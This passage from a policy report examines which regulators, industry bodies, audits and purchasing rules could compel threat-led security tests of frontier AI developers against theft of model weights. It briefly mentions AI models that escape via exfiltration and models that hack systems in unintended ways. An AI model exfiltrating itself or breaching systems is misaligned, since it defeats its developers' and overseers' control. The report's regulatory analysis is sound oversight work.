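In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to hand much of the work to the plants. In the current three-year cycle, plants will have a bigger role in writing the scenarios, and the NRC will present the results as an opportunity to learn and correct weaknesses. After that cycle, the NRC will stop running its own exercises and observe one that the plant conducts, according to its *Staff Requirements* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) gives 2028 as the end date for NRC-led exercises.

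The NRC argues in *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) that the wider changes to security inspections keep the inspections' basic goals while using about half the resources. It keeps the right to approve scenarios under the revised process and has told staff to respond promptly if plants' security gets worse.

Lyman calls the plan "legally dubious". He has a point, because the 2005 law says the Commission "shall conduct" the evaluations. The NRC could answer that watching and judging a plant's exercise counts as conducting an evaluation, and a court might agree. But the industry proposed much the same arrangement before 2001, and the 2005 law was meant to prevent it.

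The NRC also proposed looser security rules in June. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates net savings of $561 million over 30 years at one of its discount rates, including $557 million for the industry. With savings that large, regulated companies will keep asking for lighter tests. A statute for AI should therefore specify who chooses the attackers and who writes the scenarios, because the word "conduct" leaves this open to dispute.

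### Reaching developers through the banks they serve

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no authority over AI, but financial regulators can already oversee some technology companies. Under section 312L of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then jointly oversee the supplier.

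The first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover European or British subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). In November, the Treasury added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

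Google and Microsoft both train frontier models, so the regulators already oversee affiliates of two frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the first four providers designated. In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. After the July announcement, the committee said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

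Designated companies must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, as Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026) describes. In the resilience tests, a company works through a severe but plausible disruption and checks whether it could keep serving banks. The rules do not appear to require regular threat-led tests, in which hired testers try to break in, but the regulators can direct a designated company to take particular actions and could probably use that power to order one.

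The regulators oversee only the systemic services that a company provides to finance, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026), so they could not test everything the company runs. If British banks came to depend on an AI model rented through Amazon's cloud, the regulators might order a test of the servers that host it, but not of the cluster where the developer keeps the model's unreleased successor.

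The EU's system under DORA has similar limits. The European financial authorities have designated 19 technology suppliers for oversight. Their November 2025 list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models. A lead overseer can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. It can impose daily penalties on a supplier that refuses information or an inspection, but it cannot force the supplier to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the supplier.

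DORA also allows a technology company to be tested without being designated. If the company supports a bank's critical functions, its contract with the bank must require it to take part in the bank's threat-led tests. A German bank that relied on Anthropic's models to approve payments could therefore include Anthropic in its test. Several banks that use the same supplier can also test it jointly, so the supplier doesn't have to go through a separate test for each one.

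However, the bank would design such a test around risks to itself, so its testers would try to interfere with payments or steal customers' data. The bank would have little reason to pay them to target Anthropic's model weights, which Anthropic would have good reason to keep out of scope.

### Reaching developers through data centres

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would work by regulating buildings. The government introduced it in November 2025 to update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, British rules that the EU's NIS2 has since diverged from. The bill was still before Parliament in October 2026, when the clause on inspecting AI companies appeared, and it does not appear to have become law by December.

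As introduced, the bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. A large AI cluster would easily qualify. Ofcom and the technology department would jointly regulate data centres, while the Information Commissioner would regulate companies that manage other firms' IT. Other regulators would continue to oversee sectors such as energy, water and health. Each regulator could also designate critical suppliers to the essential services it oversees, so a developer whose model helped to run the electricity grid might come under the energy regulator.

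The powers are fairly strong where they apply. Inspectors under the 2018 regulations can already enter premises, demand documents, and carry out tests or direct the company to do so. They can also order improvements. The bill would raise the maximum fine to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

A data-centre operator often controls little beyond the building, the power and the cooling. If it rents space to a developer, the developer runs its own machines in a locked cage. Ofcom could usefully have testers try to talk their way past reception and reach the cage, but it could not use its power over the operator to send them into the developer's network.

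Ministers might make more progress by adding AI developers to the regulated sectors. The bill would let them add new activities through secondary legislation, which Parliament passes much faster than an Act. An activity qualifies only if it is essential to the economy or to the everyday functioning of society. Selling access to a model that millions of people use at work could meet that test before long. Training an unreleased model is less likely to qualify, because nobody depends on the model yet.

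The October clause would avoid this difficulty by dealing with AI companies directly, but it would give the power to ministers, who also promote the industry.

### New York's office for frontier developers

New York has put an office for frontier AI inside a financial regulator. The state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers, roughly those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

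The office belongs to the New York Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks and insurers. It can collect filings from developers, charge them for its running costs, make rules and publish a yearly report. The law does not appear to let it inspect a developer's systems, order a test or require a repair. If a developer fails to report or makes false statements, the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which is 0.015% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion.

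The choice of department is still promising. Its cybersecurity rules already require licensed financial companies to have penetration tests at least once a year. Companies arrange these ordinary tests themselves, but the department's staff have read many security reports and know how companies make them look better. If the AI office could borrow those staff, it would start with more relevant experience than most new regulators.

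The office could also use its rules to ask each developer whether independent testers had tried to copy the weights in the past year, and whether they had succeeded. This seems close enough to the law's purpose of transparency to survive a challenge. A rule that required testing would be much more vulnerable, since a state agency can't give itself by rule a power that the legislature withheld.

Unlike a national government, New York can't change the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to protect testers, and it has no intelligence service to tell them what foreign attackers are doing. Congress could also override New York's entire Act with a federal law.

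### A theft that interrupts nothing

All of these routes have trouble with theft of model weights, because lawmakers wrote most of the rules to keep services running. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the banks' chatbots, the data centre and the phone network that carries the stolen file all keep working. A regulator could inspect every service it oversees and correctly report no disruption.

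The critical third-party rules concern harm from the failure of a supplier's services. Financial regulators could argue that a developer's security affects financial stability because a stolen model might help criminals attack banks. That is true, but the same reasoning would apply to laptop manufacturers, and Parliament did not make them critical third parties. Stretching the rules to cover anything that might help criminals attack a bank would invite a court challenge that the developer could well win.

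Security rules protect confidentiality as well as continuity. A data centre or cloud company that let intruders copy customers' files might breach its duties even if its service kept running. Regulators therefore have some power over a host from which a thief stole a model's weights, but less over a developer that stored the weights on its own machines and provided no service from them.

A small part of the nuclear system is a much better match. Besides power plants, the NRC oversees two factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, that handle highly enriched uranium. These factories must defend against theft of the material as well as sabotage, and mock attackers test both. The uranium needs protection because of what a thief could do with it elsewhere, whether or not the theft slows production. An AI statute could adopt the same purpose almost word for word. (It would need a different way of counting,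 because the factory can at least notice that some of its uranium has gone.)

### The routes and the eight powers

In the table, "partly" usually means that the regulator has the power over services or buildings connected with a developer, but not over the developer's own research systems.

| Power | Critical suppliers to finance (UK and DORA) | UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | New York's RAISE office | What a statute must add |
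|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Designate developers | Partly; if finance depends on them | Partly; data centres and some suppliers | Partly; the Act sets the threshold | Designation based on the danger of theft |
| 2. Order a test and set its date | Partly; UK regulators can direct action, DORA overseers can only inspect and recommend | Partly; inspectors can order tests of covered systems | No | A duty to undergo threat-led tests, including on unreleased models |
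| 3. Approve scope, scenarios and testers | Partly; for services to finance | Partly; for covered systems | No | A right to include the weights, and a ban on testers who also supply the defences |
| 4. Make the intrusion lawful | No; needs consent | Partly; inspectors' own tests, within their powers | No; federal law also applies | Protection for private testers and on a host's machines |
| 5. Receive and pass on intelligence | Partly; through national cyber agencies | Partly; through GCHQ | No regular route | A route to cleared testers |
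| 6. Obtain full results and keep them secret | Yes, for services to finance | Yes, for covered systems | Partly; receives filings and incident reports | Access to all findings about the weights |
| 7. Require repairs and penalise refusal | Partly; the UK can direct repairs, DORA relies on pressure from banks | Yes, for covered companies | No; the attorney general can sue over reporting | Repair deadlines and larger fines in New York |
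| 8. Share or recognise tests across borders | Partly; UK and EU regulators cooperate | Partly; can share information with some partners | No | Agreements between the countries where developers work |

To use the financial route, Parliament would have to amend section 312L so that the Treasury could designate a developer because of the harm its model might do to banks if stolen. Parliament would also have to let the regulators look beyond the services that developers provide to financial firms. This route would draw on the Bank of England's experience of overseeing threat-led tests, which is greater than any other candidate's. But the Bank would then be responsible for a danger that is just as serious for hospitals and power companies, and its supervisors would naturally put banks first.

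The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be easier to adapt because it already covers many industries and would put Ofcom in charge of data centres. Parliament could add frontier developers as a separate sector, apply a version of section 105O to them, and state the purpose: "The regulator may order a test of whether an intruder could copy a frontier model, even if the copying would not interrupt any service." Like UK AISI, Ofcom would still need American cooperation to reach most of the weights.

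New York's legislature would have to give its office powers to enter, test, order repairs and impose larger penalties, along with a secrecy rule that exempts test reports from public records requests. The office could start before Congress acts by testing developers that consent and have staff or servers in the state. For other developers, Congress would have to protect the testers under federal law, and once it was legislating, it might prefer a federal authority.

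## Industry bodies, private auditors and government purchasing

Developers, trade bodies and customers could arrange threat-led tests by contract, without waiting for legislation. A developer that agrees to a test can also give most of the permission its testers need. Problems arise when a developer refuses a test or receives a report it doesn't like. Private schemes in other industries have handled this mostly by relying on the power of a statute or an indispensable supplier.

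### Tests that developers commission themselves

A developer can hire testers whenever it wants. The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, for example, called for independent experts to test the company's security regularly and broadly, with the findings going to its own managers. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 without needing anyone's approval.

Outsiders would also have trouble comparing different developers' tests. Mitch and colleagues note that the security plans of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on various standards, some written for AI and some for ordinary computer systems.

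The Pentagon's experience shows the risk of relying on companies to vouch for their own security. It at first let contractors certify that they followed its cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors with no multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and poor control of known vulnerabilities. These basic controls are much easier to check than whether a spy could copy a model. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win work.

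Banks that lead their own tests under the UK's STAR-FS scheme must keep a regulator informed. An AI developer could follow the same procedure, but it would have no regulator to inform.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes security advice, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If one developer caught an intruder using a new technique, the others could check their own networks for it.

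According to Hurel and colleagues, the Forum also lists three functions for outside assessors: confirming that a developer's own evaluations are sound, checking its safety claims by independent methods, and supplying skills or staff the developer lacks. The Forum expects this work to complement a developer's internal processes, not replace them.

The Forum does not supervise its members. It has no binding security rules, no inspectors and no power to fine anyone. Its board is made up of members' representatives, so an official who wanted to test OpenAI's defences would be asking permission from a board that includes OpenAI. Developers can also leave or decline to join. Mitch and colleagues see the Forum as a possible foundation for an industry regulator, but found no existing body large enough for the job.

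### CREST and the quality of testers

CREST helps the Bank of England accredit testers for CBEST. It examines individual testers and checks security companies' methods, staff and insurance. Members must follow a code of conduct, and CREST can investigate complaints and withdraw accreditation.

CREST accredits testing firms, but it does not choose which banks need a test, read the findings for a regulator or make a bank fix anything. Its accreditation is valuable mainly because clients and regulators require it. If AI developers could use any tester, a firm that lost its accreditation for writing lenient reports might lose very little business.

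An AI testing authority could save a lot of work by using CREST's existing examinations and adding a module on model weights and large computing clusters. But it should not rely on them completely. In 2020, leaked documents suggested that staff at NCC Group, a large testing company, had shared material that would help colleagues pass CREST's exams. CREST also depends on fees from testing companies, so somebody else needs to check how strictly it examines them.

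### RAND's certification consortium

Mitch and colleagues outline a more ambitious industry body, the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO). Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow its rules. One committee would write security standards and another would accredit auditors. A third would review the audits and decide which developers to certify, and a neutral panel would hear disputes. Government officials could attend meetings but not vote.

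A developer would register its model, assess its own security and then undergo an independent audit. FASSO would list certified models in a public register. If an audit found a serious failing, the developer would have to submit a repair plan, and auditors could return to check the work. If the developer did not carry out the plan, FASSO could suspend or withdraw the certificate and publish a summary of the violation.

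The plan provides for audits and regular vulnerability scans, but not the government penetration tests that RAND's regulatory plan, SAFE-AI, would require. FASSO's members could add a threat-led test to their standards, but they would have to vote to let outside testers attack their own networks.

FASSO's committees also create a security problem, because Mitch and colleagues would include representatives of leading developers on them. An OpenAI employee might then read about weaknesses in Anthropic's network. FASSO would be safer if it employed full-time staff to read the audits and showed developers' representatives only combined findings.

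Mitch and colleagues rate FASSO's incentives as the weakest among their three compliance plans. They expect it to set fairly lenient standards because strict ones would drive members away. Its best feature is that engineers who helped write a rule are more likely to follow it sensibly, and may know a cheap measure that works better than an expensive one.

### Where payment card rules get their force

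The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private rulebook for companies that handle card data. It requires penetration tests at least once a year. Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the council that maintains the standard.

The card companies, not the council, enforce the standard through contracts with banks, which pass the requirements and penalties on to the shops they serve. A shop that refuses to comply could lose the ability to take cards, which for most shops would be worse than any likely fine.

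Mitch and colleagues conclude that industry-led schemes such as PCI DSS still depend on powers authorised by government. That seems overstated for payment cards. Nevada has written the standard into law, but Visa would have plenty of power over shops without such laws.

AI developers have a few suppliers that are almost as hard to replace. A cloud host or chip maker could refuse to serve any developer that had not undergone a threat-led test. However, Google trains frontier models and hosts other developers, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, so these companies would be judging their rivals and their own investments. A chip maker has no obvious reason to turn away some of its biggest customers.

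### How NERC got its powers

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a better model because it started as a voluntary industry body and later acquired legal powers. The industry created it after a 1965 blackout left more than 30 million people without power in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Some companies did not fully follow its standards and NERC could not compel them, so it asked Congress for help. Congress acted in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

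Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, added by the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies a single organisation to write and enforce standards for the main electricity grid. FERC chose NERC in 2006. The organisation must be independent of the companies it oversees, although they have a say in its decisions. Every company that owns, operates or uses the main grid has to comply with the standards, whether or not it is a member of NERC.

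NERC drafts a standard with industry experts, puts it to a vote of industry representatives, and then sends it to FERC. The standard becomes binding if FERC approves it. FERC can return a draft it considers inadequate or order NERC to address a particular subject, but it can't write the standard itself.

Six regional organisations carry out most of the audits under agreements with NERC. They audit the companies with the most important control duties at least every three years. If an auditor finds a violation, the company normally has to fix it and show that it has done so.

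NERC or a regional organisation can propose a fine after giving the company a chance to respond. NERC then files the penalty with FERC, which has 30 days to decide whether to review it. The legal maximum is more than $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC imposed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its security standards. NERC did not name the company in the public filing, but reporters soon identified it as Duke Energy.

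Even this system doesn't require threat-led tests. Operators of the most important control systems must actively look for vulnerabilities at least once every three years, but they may do so on a test copy of the system. A 2019 government review cited by Mitch and colleagues found that NERC's security standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards body. The industry helps to write the rules, and FERC has limited power to push it further.

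### A similar statute for AI

Congress could use section 215 as a template. The Commerce Department would certify one organisation. Every developer above a threshold would have to register with that organisation and pay it fees under a fixed formula. A majority of the organisation's board should have no financial interest in any developer.

The organisation would write the security standards, including rules for threat-led tests, and the department would approve them. Congress should improve on section 215 by letting the department write a standard itself if the organisation misses a deadline. Otherwise developers could delay an unwelcome test for years by arguing about the draft.

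The central clause might read: "A registered developer must undergo a threat-led test when the organisation directs it to, using testers the organisation has approved, and must complete the repairs the organisation requires." The organisation could fine a developer that did not comply, and the department could review the fine. Testers would still need the legal protection described earlier, because a private standard can't authorise them to enter a cloud host's machines.

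Section 215 also requires the certified organisation to seek recognition in Canada and Mexico, because the grid crosses both borders. An equivalent organisation for AI could seek recognition from Britain and the EU. Both might prefer it to an American intelligence agency, though they would probably want seats on its board.

A joint testing scheme needs a clause on competition law, because American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors. Developers that agreed not to use an untested cloud host, for example, might face a claim that they had organised a boycott. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it does not clearly cover joint testing, and Congress has recently renewed it only for short periods.

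Companies can abuse a private standards body to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to vote down a proposal that would have allowed plastic pipes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the association's role in writing safety codes did not protect a company behind the scheme from antitrust claims. Large AI developers could similarly vote for security rules that only they could afford.

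The statute should therefore protect developers only when they write or follow a standard that the department has approved, or share test findings through the organisation's staff. It should give no protection to agreements on prices, wages or customers. An agreement to delay new models until everyone has passed a test might improve security, but it would also let companies avoid competing, so the department should have to approve each one. An American exemption would not apply in Europe, where developers would need separate protection.

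### Illinois's annual audits

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the only one of the three main state laws on frontier AI that requires an independent audit. The other two are California's law and New York's RAISE Act. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

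The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to roughly the same large developers as New York's law. From 2028 they must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check whether they have done so.

The audit covers security against theft. Each framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Act does not define "unreleased". The sensible reading includes any weights the developer has not published, but a developer could argue that a model counts as released once customers can use it through a chatbot.

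The developer largely decides what protection to promise, and the auditor checks whether it kept the promise, as under the EU's Code of Practice. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, which might expose some weaknesses, but the Act sets no minimum level of security.

An auditor could not use the Act to launch a live attack. The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which most naturally means documents and records. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. But a developer could promise regular threat-led tests in its framework. The auditor would then have to check that the tests took place, and the state could seek a fine if they had not. Few developers are likely to make that promise, because it would expose them to a fine they could otherwise avoid.

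The developer receives the full report. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. It can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. These redactions are reasonable in a public document, but the Act gives the two state bodies no right to the full version. For example, they might learn that the auditor recommended better access controls but not that half the research staff could copy the weights.

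The reporting rules also do not cover every theft. A developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model and use it quietly for years without causing a reportable incident under that provision.

The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. These rules are useful, but the developer still chooses the auditor, and there are only a few developers to work for. If one dropped an auditor for being too strict, the auditor could lose a large share of its income.

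The maximum fines are the same as New York's and also apply to a developer that fails to have an audit. The auditor can recommend repairs, but nobody can order the developer to make them. A future federal law could also take over part of the job, because developers can comply with the Act by following equivalent federal rules that the state has accepted.

### California's bills

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights but does not require an independent audit. Two other bills from 2025 would have used private assessors, but neither appears to have become law by December 2026.

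SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Each body would have had to explain how it dealt with risks including cyber threats and "exfiltration", the copying of a model to an outside system. The bill listed exfiltration alongside models that act on their own, so the provision may have been aimed more at models that escape than at models that are stolen. A private body could probably have made a live attack a condition of certification, but the bill did not require one. The certifying body would have seen the detailed results, while the attorney general and legislature would have received its annual report.

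The legal defence is a more attractive reward than a certificate. It would also have been risky for the public, because a developer could have chosen the most lenient certifying body and then used that body's approval in court against people its model had harmed.

AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, dealt only with auditors. They would have had to enrol on a state register before doing AI audits that other state laws required, and the public could have reported their misconduct. The bill would also have set rules on conflicts of interest and had auditors report to the companies they audited. It did not require any developer to have an audit, so the law that required the audit would have determined whether it covered theft or included an attack.

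### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is one page long, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

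The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, in which each company promises internal controls over its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports.

The outside auditor is supposed to assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Those controls concern what models can do and whether they "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The quoted commitments do not mention protecting the weights from theft, which is a different task. A company could choose to include it in the audit and let the auditor attempt a break-in, but the commitments require neither.

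The results go to a committee of the company's board, and the signatories did not promise to show them to the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the companies will meet to develop standards. By December there was no public sign that any signatory had commissioned an attack on its own network under the accord. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law, and a senator drafting a testing bill could fairly quote them on that.

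Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei made the promise as part of an argument for controlling the pace of AI progress, so the evaluators will presumably focus on the models. Neither pledge is known to include a test of defences against theft, or to give a public authority the right to see the results.

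Embedded evaluators could still be useful in a threat-led test as members of the control group. Because they work inside the company every day, they could notice if managers had left an important system out of the scope. Separate testers would have to carry out the secret attacks, since the network's defenders know the evaluators.

Testers could usefully imitate an attacker who gets in through an outside evaluator. Hurel and colleagues list stolen credentials among the risks of outside access, and an evaluator with a powerful account would be an obvious target for a spy. The first scenario for a test at Anthropic or OpenAI might reasonably be that someone has taken over an embedded evaluator's laptop.

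### Government purchasing

A government that buys AI models can refuse to buy from developers with weak security. Mitch and colleagues base their SecureAI plan on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves cloud services for US government use. Under the plan, the White House budget office would issue a policy, federal purchasing rules would require approval, and the FedRAMP office would run the scheme.

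The office would first decide how sensitive the government's use of a model was. The developer would then submit a plan showing how it met the requirements and hire an accredited assessor to test its security. An approved developer could sell to agencies for a fixed period, such as two years, while continuing to scan for vulnerabilities and report incidents. If the developer failed to fix a serious problem, the office could suspend or revoke its approval and warn other agencies that used its models.

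The government could start this by memorandum, without an Act of Congress, but another administration could end it the same way. RAND's design builds on a 2022 budget office memorandum about software security, which the office withdrew in January 2026.

FedRAMP already has some experience of simulated attacks. In 2023 it added red-team exercises to its requirements for cloud services that handle more sensitive data, but these exercises test the service that the government buys. Mitch and colleagues point out that developers can offer models through approved clouds without applying all the same controls to the systems where they develop the models. An agency's copy of a model might therefore be well protected while an identical copy sits on a poorly secured research server.

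SecureAI's security levels have a related flaw, because they depend on what the government does with the model. A developer whose model handled personnel records would need less protection than one whose model analysed top-secret intelligence. That makes sense for protecting the government's data, but a thief could misuse either developer's weights. Any approval of a frontier model should therefore require strong protection of the weights, however an agency uses the model.

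Purchasing rules also reach only companies that want government contracts. A developer with $20 billion in revenue might give up $200 million of federal business to avoid an expensive test. Mitch and colleagues expect very strict rules to deter some developers and leave agencies without the best models. Officials also sometimes get round such rules, as when delays in FedRAMP led some agencies to use cloud services it had not approved.

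The government might also end a contract over something unrelated to security, such as a dispute about how the military uses a model. It would then lose its power to require tests of that developer.

But a supplier that lies about its security can lose more than the contract. The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from companies that defraud it, and lets employees sue on its behalf. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity. If a contract required a threat-led test, the developer's security staff would therefore have a strong incentive to report a rigged test.

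### Speed, expertise and conflicts of interest

Private arrangements are attractive partly because they can start quickly. Six companies could agree to a one-page accord in September, whereas a new regulator might not order its first test for years. Private testers also have up-to-date skills, and companies that volunteer for testing are usually more cooperative than those forced into it.

These advantages are greatest for the first few tests, when developers and testers are still working out how to attack a cluster safely. They shrink once a test finds a flaw that is expensive to fix. A developer that has volunteered can postpone the repair, change testers or leave the scheme, and it will be most tempted to do so when its competitors are about to release better models.

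Auditors' incentives are a problem even if everyone involved is honest. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a separate board to inspect auditors of listed companies and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The dispute over mock attackers at nuclear plants raised the same concern. A law on AI audits should include similar bans and let an independent body choose the auditor, even if the developer pays.

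Private testers would usually lack secret intelligence as well, although an industry body can get some help. NERC's information-sharing centre works with the Energy Department to warn electricity companies about threats, partly using classified information. An AI industry body could have a similar arrangement, but the intelligence services would probably share less with it than with a public authority, particularly if its members included foreign companies.

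Neither FASSO nor SecureAI exists, so the table shows them as RAND designed them. It omits the White House accord and the embedded evaluators because they confer none of the eight powers. What an auditor can do under them depends on the developer.

| Power | FASSO | Illinois audits | SecureAI | What a statute must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Designate developers | No; developers choose to join | Yes, through the Act's threshold | Partly; only suppliers to the government | Compulsory registration with the testing body |
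| 2. Order a test and set its date | Partly; members could agree to it | No; requires an audit, not an attack | Partly; could make a test a condition of approval | A duty that applies to every frontier developer |
| 3. Approve scope, scenarios and testers | Partly; accredits auditors | No; the developer chooses the auditor | Partly; accredits assessors | Independent selection, and a right to block a weak plan |
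| 4. Make the intrusion lawful | No; needs consent | No; needs consent | No; needs consent | Protection for testers, including on a host's machines |
| 5. Receive and pass on intelligence | No regular route | No | Partly; agencies could brief cleared assessors | A regular route to cleared testers |
| 6. Obtain full results and keep them secret | Partly; reviews audits, but has no special legal protection | Partly; the state receives redacted reports | Partly; reviews plans and test results | Full access for the authority's staff, but not for rival developers |
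| 7. Require repairs and penalise refusal | Partly; can withdraw a certificate | Partly; modest fines, but no repair orders | Partly; can withdraw approval | Repair deadlines and substantial fines |
| 8. Share or recognise tests across borders | Partly; foreign developers could join | No | No | Recognition agreements with other governments |

Federal agencies could use part of the purchasing route now, before anyone sets up SecureAI or passes a statute. An agency negotiating a large contract could add a condition that the developer let an independent team try to copy the weights of the model it is selling, from any system where it keeps them, and show the agency the result. If the developer refused, the agency would have to drop the condition or go without the model.

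## Dividing the role among several bodies

None of the candidates has to do the whole job, since no single body does it in finance. In a CBEST test, the regulator selects the firm and follows up on the fixes, one private company gathers the intelligence, another carries out the attack, and CREST examines the people who lead the work. The NCSC also has a small part. According to the Bank of England, the regulator checks during scoping whether the firm has joined the NCSC's Early Warning Service, which is free and alerts organisations to threats against their networks, partly from feeds unavailable elsewhere.

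The European Commission lets one company supply both the intelligence and the testers, but the two teams must be separate, and the intelligence staff may not help defend the tested firm's network at the same time. A similar rule would have prevented the US nuclear regulator's dispute over Wackenhut.

Several of these divisions would suit AI. An intelligence agency could brief the testers without choosing which developer to test or punishing it, and private companies could carry out the attack. An AI institute could tell the testing authority when a new model had become worth stealing.

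However, the authority that can order a test should also follow up the repairs. Under DORA, the testing authority and the firm's supervisor can be different bodies, but the firm must send its repair plan to both. The European Commission also wants test managers to work closely with supervisors so that they interpret the findings in the same way. An AI developer has no supervisor to receive the plan, so if the testing authority doesn't follow it up, probably nobody will.

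### What each candidate holds now

In the table, "held" means a body has the power over frontier developers now, or will have it from the date shown. "Partly" means the power covers only some developers or systems, or applies only with the developer's consent. "Statute" means the body would need new legislation to have the power.

| Candidate | 1. Designate | 2. Order | 3. Approve plan | 4. Make lawful | 5. Use intelligence | 6. Get results | 7. Require repairs | 8. Work across borders |
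|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Statute | Statute | Statute | Statute | Partly | Partly | Statute | Partly |
| CAISI | Statute | Statute | Statute | Statute | Partly | Partly | Statute | Partly |
| NSA | Statute | Statute | Partly | Partly | Held | Partly | Statute | Partly |
| CISA | Statute | Statute | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Statute | Partly |
| NCSC | Statute | Statute | Partly | Partly | Held | Partly | Statute | Partly |
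| European AI Office | Held | Statute | Partly | Statute | Statute | Held | Partly | Partly |
| NIS2 authorities | Partly | Partly | Partly | Statute | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Financial regulators, through critical suppliers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Statute | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Ofcom | Statute | Statute | Statute | Statute | Statute | Statute | Statute | Statute |
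| New York's RAISE office (from January 2027) | Partly | Statute | Statute | Statute | Statute | Partly | Statute | Statute |
| Illinois audits (from 2028) | Held | Statute | Statute | Statute | Statute | Partly | Partly | Statute |

The table leaves out FASSO and SecureAI, which nobody has set up, and the powers in the UK's unfinished Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ofcom's row has the fewest entries because it can order tests only of telecoms companies.

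Combining existing bodies would not supply all the powers needed in either the United States or the EU. In the United States, none of CAISI, the NSA and CISA can designate developers, order tests or require repairs, so however they shared the work, they could test only a developer that agreed. In the EU, the AI Office and the NIS2 authorities together have at least part of every power except the one that makes the intrusion lawful. But many of those partial powers concern audits, scans and cloud services, so even combined they are not enough for a threat-led test.

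### A regulator, a cyber agency and private testers

The developer in the earlier example has its head office in California, its weights in a rented Irish data centre and some of its staff in London. Suppose Congress has given a civilian regulator the powers it needs, the NSA will supply intelligence, and private testers with security clearances will carry out the simulated attacks.

The regulator designates the developer and sets a date. The developer could challenge the designation in court, but it would have few grounds if the threshold were public and based on computing power. The developer then forms a control group, which should include someone senior from the data-centre company. Both CBEST and the EU's rules allow this when an outside supplier runs important systems.

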